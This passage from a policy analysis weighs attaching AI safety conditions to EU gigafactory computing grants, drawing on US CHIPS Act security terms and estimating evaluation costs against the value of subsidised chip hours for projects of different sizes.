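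A simpler rule would not necessarily help applicants. The Commission expects its whole reform to cut administrative costs by at least 25%, but the European Court of Auditors thinks the burden on national and regional authorities and recipients may stay the same or get worse (D'Alfonso, Mileusnic and Peters, 2026, *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework*). Both could be right if the Commission saves a lot of work while companies fill in much the same forms.

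#### The American chip grants

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 is a better test of whether strict conditions deter large companies. Congress provided $39 billion to support chip factories and attached security limits. For ten years, a recipient could not substantially expand its advanced chipmaking in China or a few other countries. It also could not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations. If it broke these rules, the Commerce Department could take back the whole grant. Companies with the largest awards also had to share part of any unexpectedly high profits.

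Some companies objected. In March 2023, Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, called some of the conditions unacceptable, but TSMC later took $6.6 billion. By February 2024 the department had received more than 600 expressions of interest. Makers of the most advanced chips alone had asked for over $70 billion, and the department planned to give them about $28 billion.

The department expected its grants to cover roughly 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, similar to the public share of a gigafactory in phase one. So a modest share of public money was enough to get companies to accept tough terms. But American officials were limiting things they could count, such as production capacity and the floor space of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. What an AI model can do is harder to measure, and companies might resist limits on it more.

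The grants were also slow. The department announced its first preliminary award 16 months after the law passed and did not complete most of the large ones until late 2024. It is impossible to say how much of the delay the security limits caused, because officials were also negotiating over money, building plans and profit-sharing.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to drop the repayment and profit-sharing terms on grants it had already paid. A government that owns part of a company has a reason not to punish it. This is an argument for EuroHPC's decision to buy computing time instead of owning part of the machines.

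#### What worries gigafactory investors

There is little direct evidence from gigafactory bidders. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes Markus Kemper, president of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, who expects the joint Portuguese and Spanish project at Sines to attract many German investors but worries about bureaucracy. The article interprets this as a worry about permits and the number of agencies that have to sign. Kemper is not a bidder, and he was not talking about AI safety.

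This still matters because a winning consortium has only 18 months to start operating. If a safety condition required another agency's approval before opening, the consortium would have to wait for that as well as its building permits. A condition that applies when a customer books a large training run would not delay the opening.

The Portuguese government has approved up to €200 million for computing time in the first stage, and EuroHPC would match it. Public money would then cover about 10% of the project's total cost of about €4 billion. Chipmakers accepted the American terms for public shares in this range.

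### Whether developers would go elsewhere

Supporters of conditions think that whoever takes public money should accept public terms. WWF's Carl Richter makes this argument for the "do no significant harm" rule, which he sees as a way to keep EU funds from going to polluters. The European Parliament took a similar position on AI when it voted by a large majority to base access to supercomputers on ethical requirements. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the money, so a funding condition is much milder than a law.

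Critics reply that developers will avoid such conditions by going elsewhere. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, refused to sign the Code of Practice and said it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. That code is tied to the AI Act, which applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them. A funding condition is easier to escape, because the developer only has to rent other chips.

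A European condition could not stop a well-funded developer that was determined to build a dangerous model, because there are plenty of other chips. At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase one. Even if public bodies bought about a third of the computing time, the most that the 17% cap allows, they would control only about 75,000 of these. Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 H100s at a single American site in 2024. For the same reason, the condition could hardly leave the European AI industry short of computing power.

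The price of computing time matters more for smaller developers. In 2025, specialist cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and the largest American clouds generally charged more. Prices change quickly, so the table below uses both €2 and €4. Suppose that an outside evaluation costs €250,000 and that a month's delay costs a start-up another €300,000 in salaries and rent:

| Project | Chip hours | Value of free hours at €2 | Value of free hours at €4 | Testing and delay as a share of that value |
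|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small biology project | 50,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 | 275% to 550% |
| Medium project | 500,000 | €1 million | €2 million | 28% to 55% |
| Project at the size limit for the full test | 2.8 million | €5.6 million | €11.2 million | 5% to 10% |
| The software start-up | 4.8 million | €9.6 million | €19.2 million | 3% to 6% |

The software start-up is unlikely to give up €9.6 million of free computing to avoid costs of €550,000. Most universities could not afford to rent that many hours. But the small biology project can rent its 50,000 hours privately for €100,000 and skip the test, which would cost more than the hours are worth.

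The critics are therefore mostly wrong about large projects and right about small, sensitive ones. A funder of AI safety has good reason to want to see those small projects, and it could keep more of them if it paid for the evaluation and used a test that takes days instead of weeks. This would remove most of the burden, though a laboratory with something to hide would still leave.

A gigafactory's private customers are a separate problem because they pay the market price and get no subsidy in return for accepting conditions. But the conditions would add little to that price. A site with 25,000 chips that sells 70% of its time sells about 153 million chip-hours a year. If the operator spent €2 million a year on 15 safety staff, that would add about 1.3 cents to each chip-hour, less than 1% of a €2 price.

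Having to explain a project could put customers off. A company training a model for a secret product, for example, may prefer a cloud provider that asks no questions. Questioning only large or sensitive bookings would limit this, and an independent evaluator could read the answers in confidence. Some legitimate customers would probably still move to an American cloud, but nobody has good data on how many.
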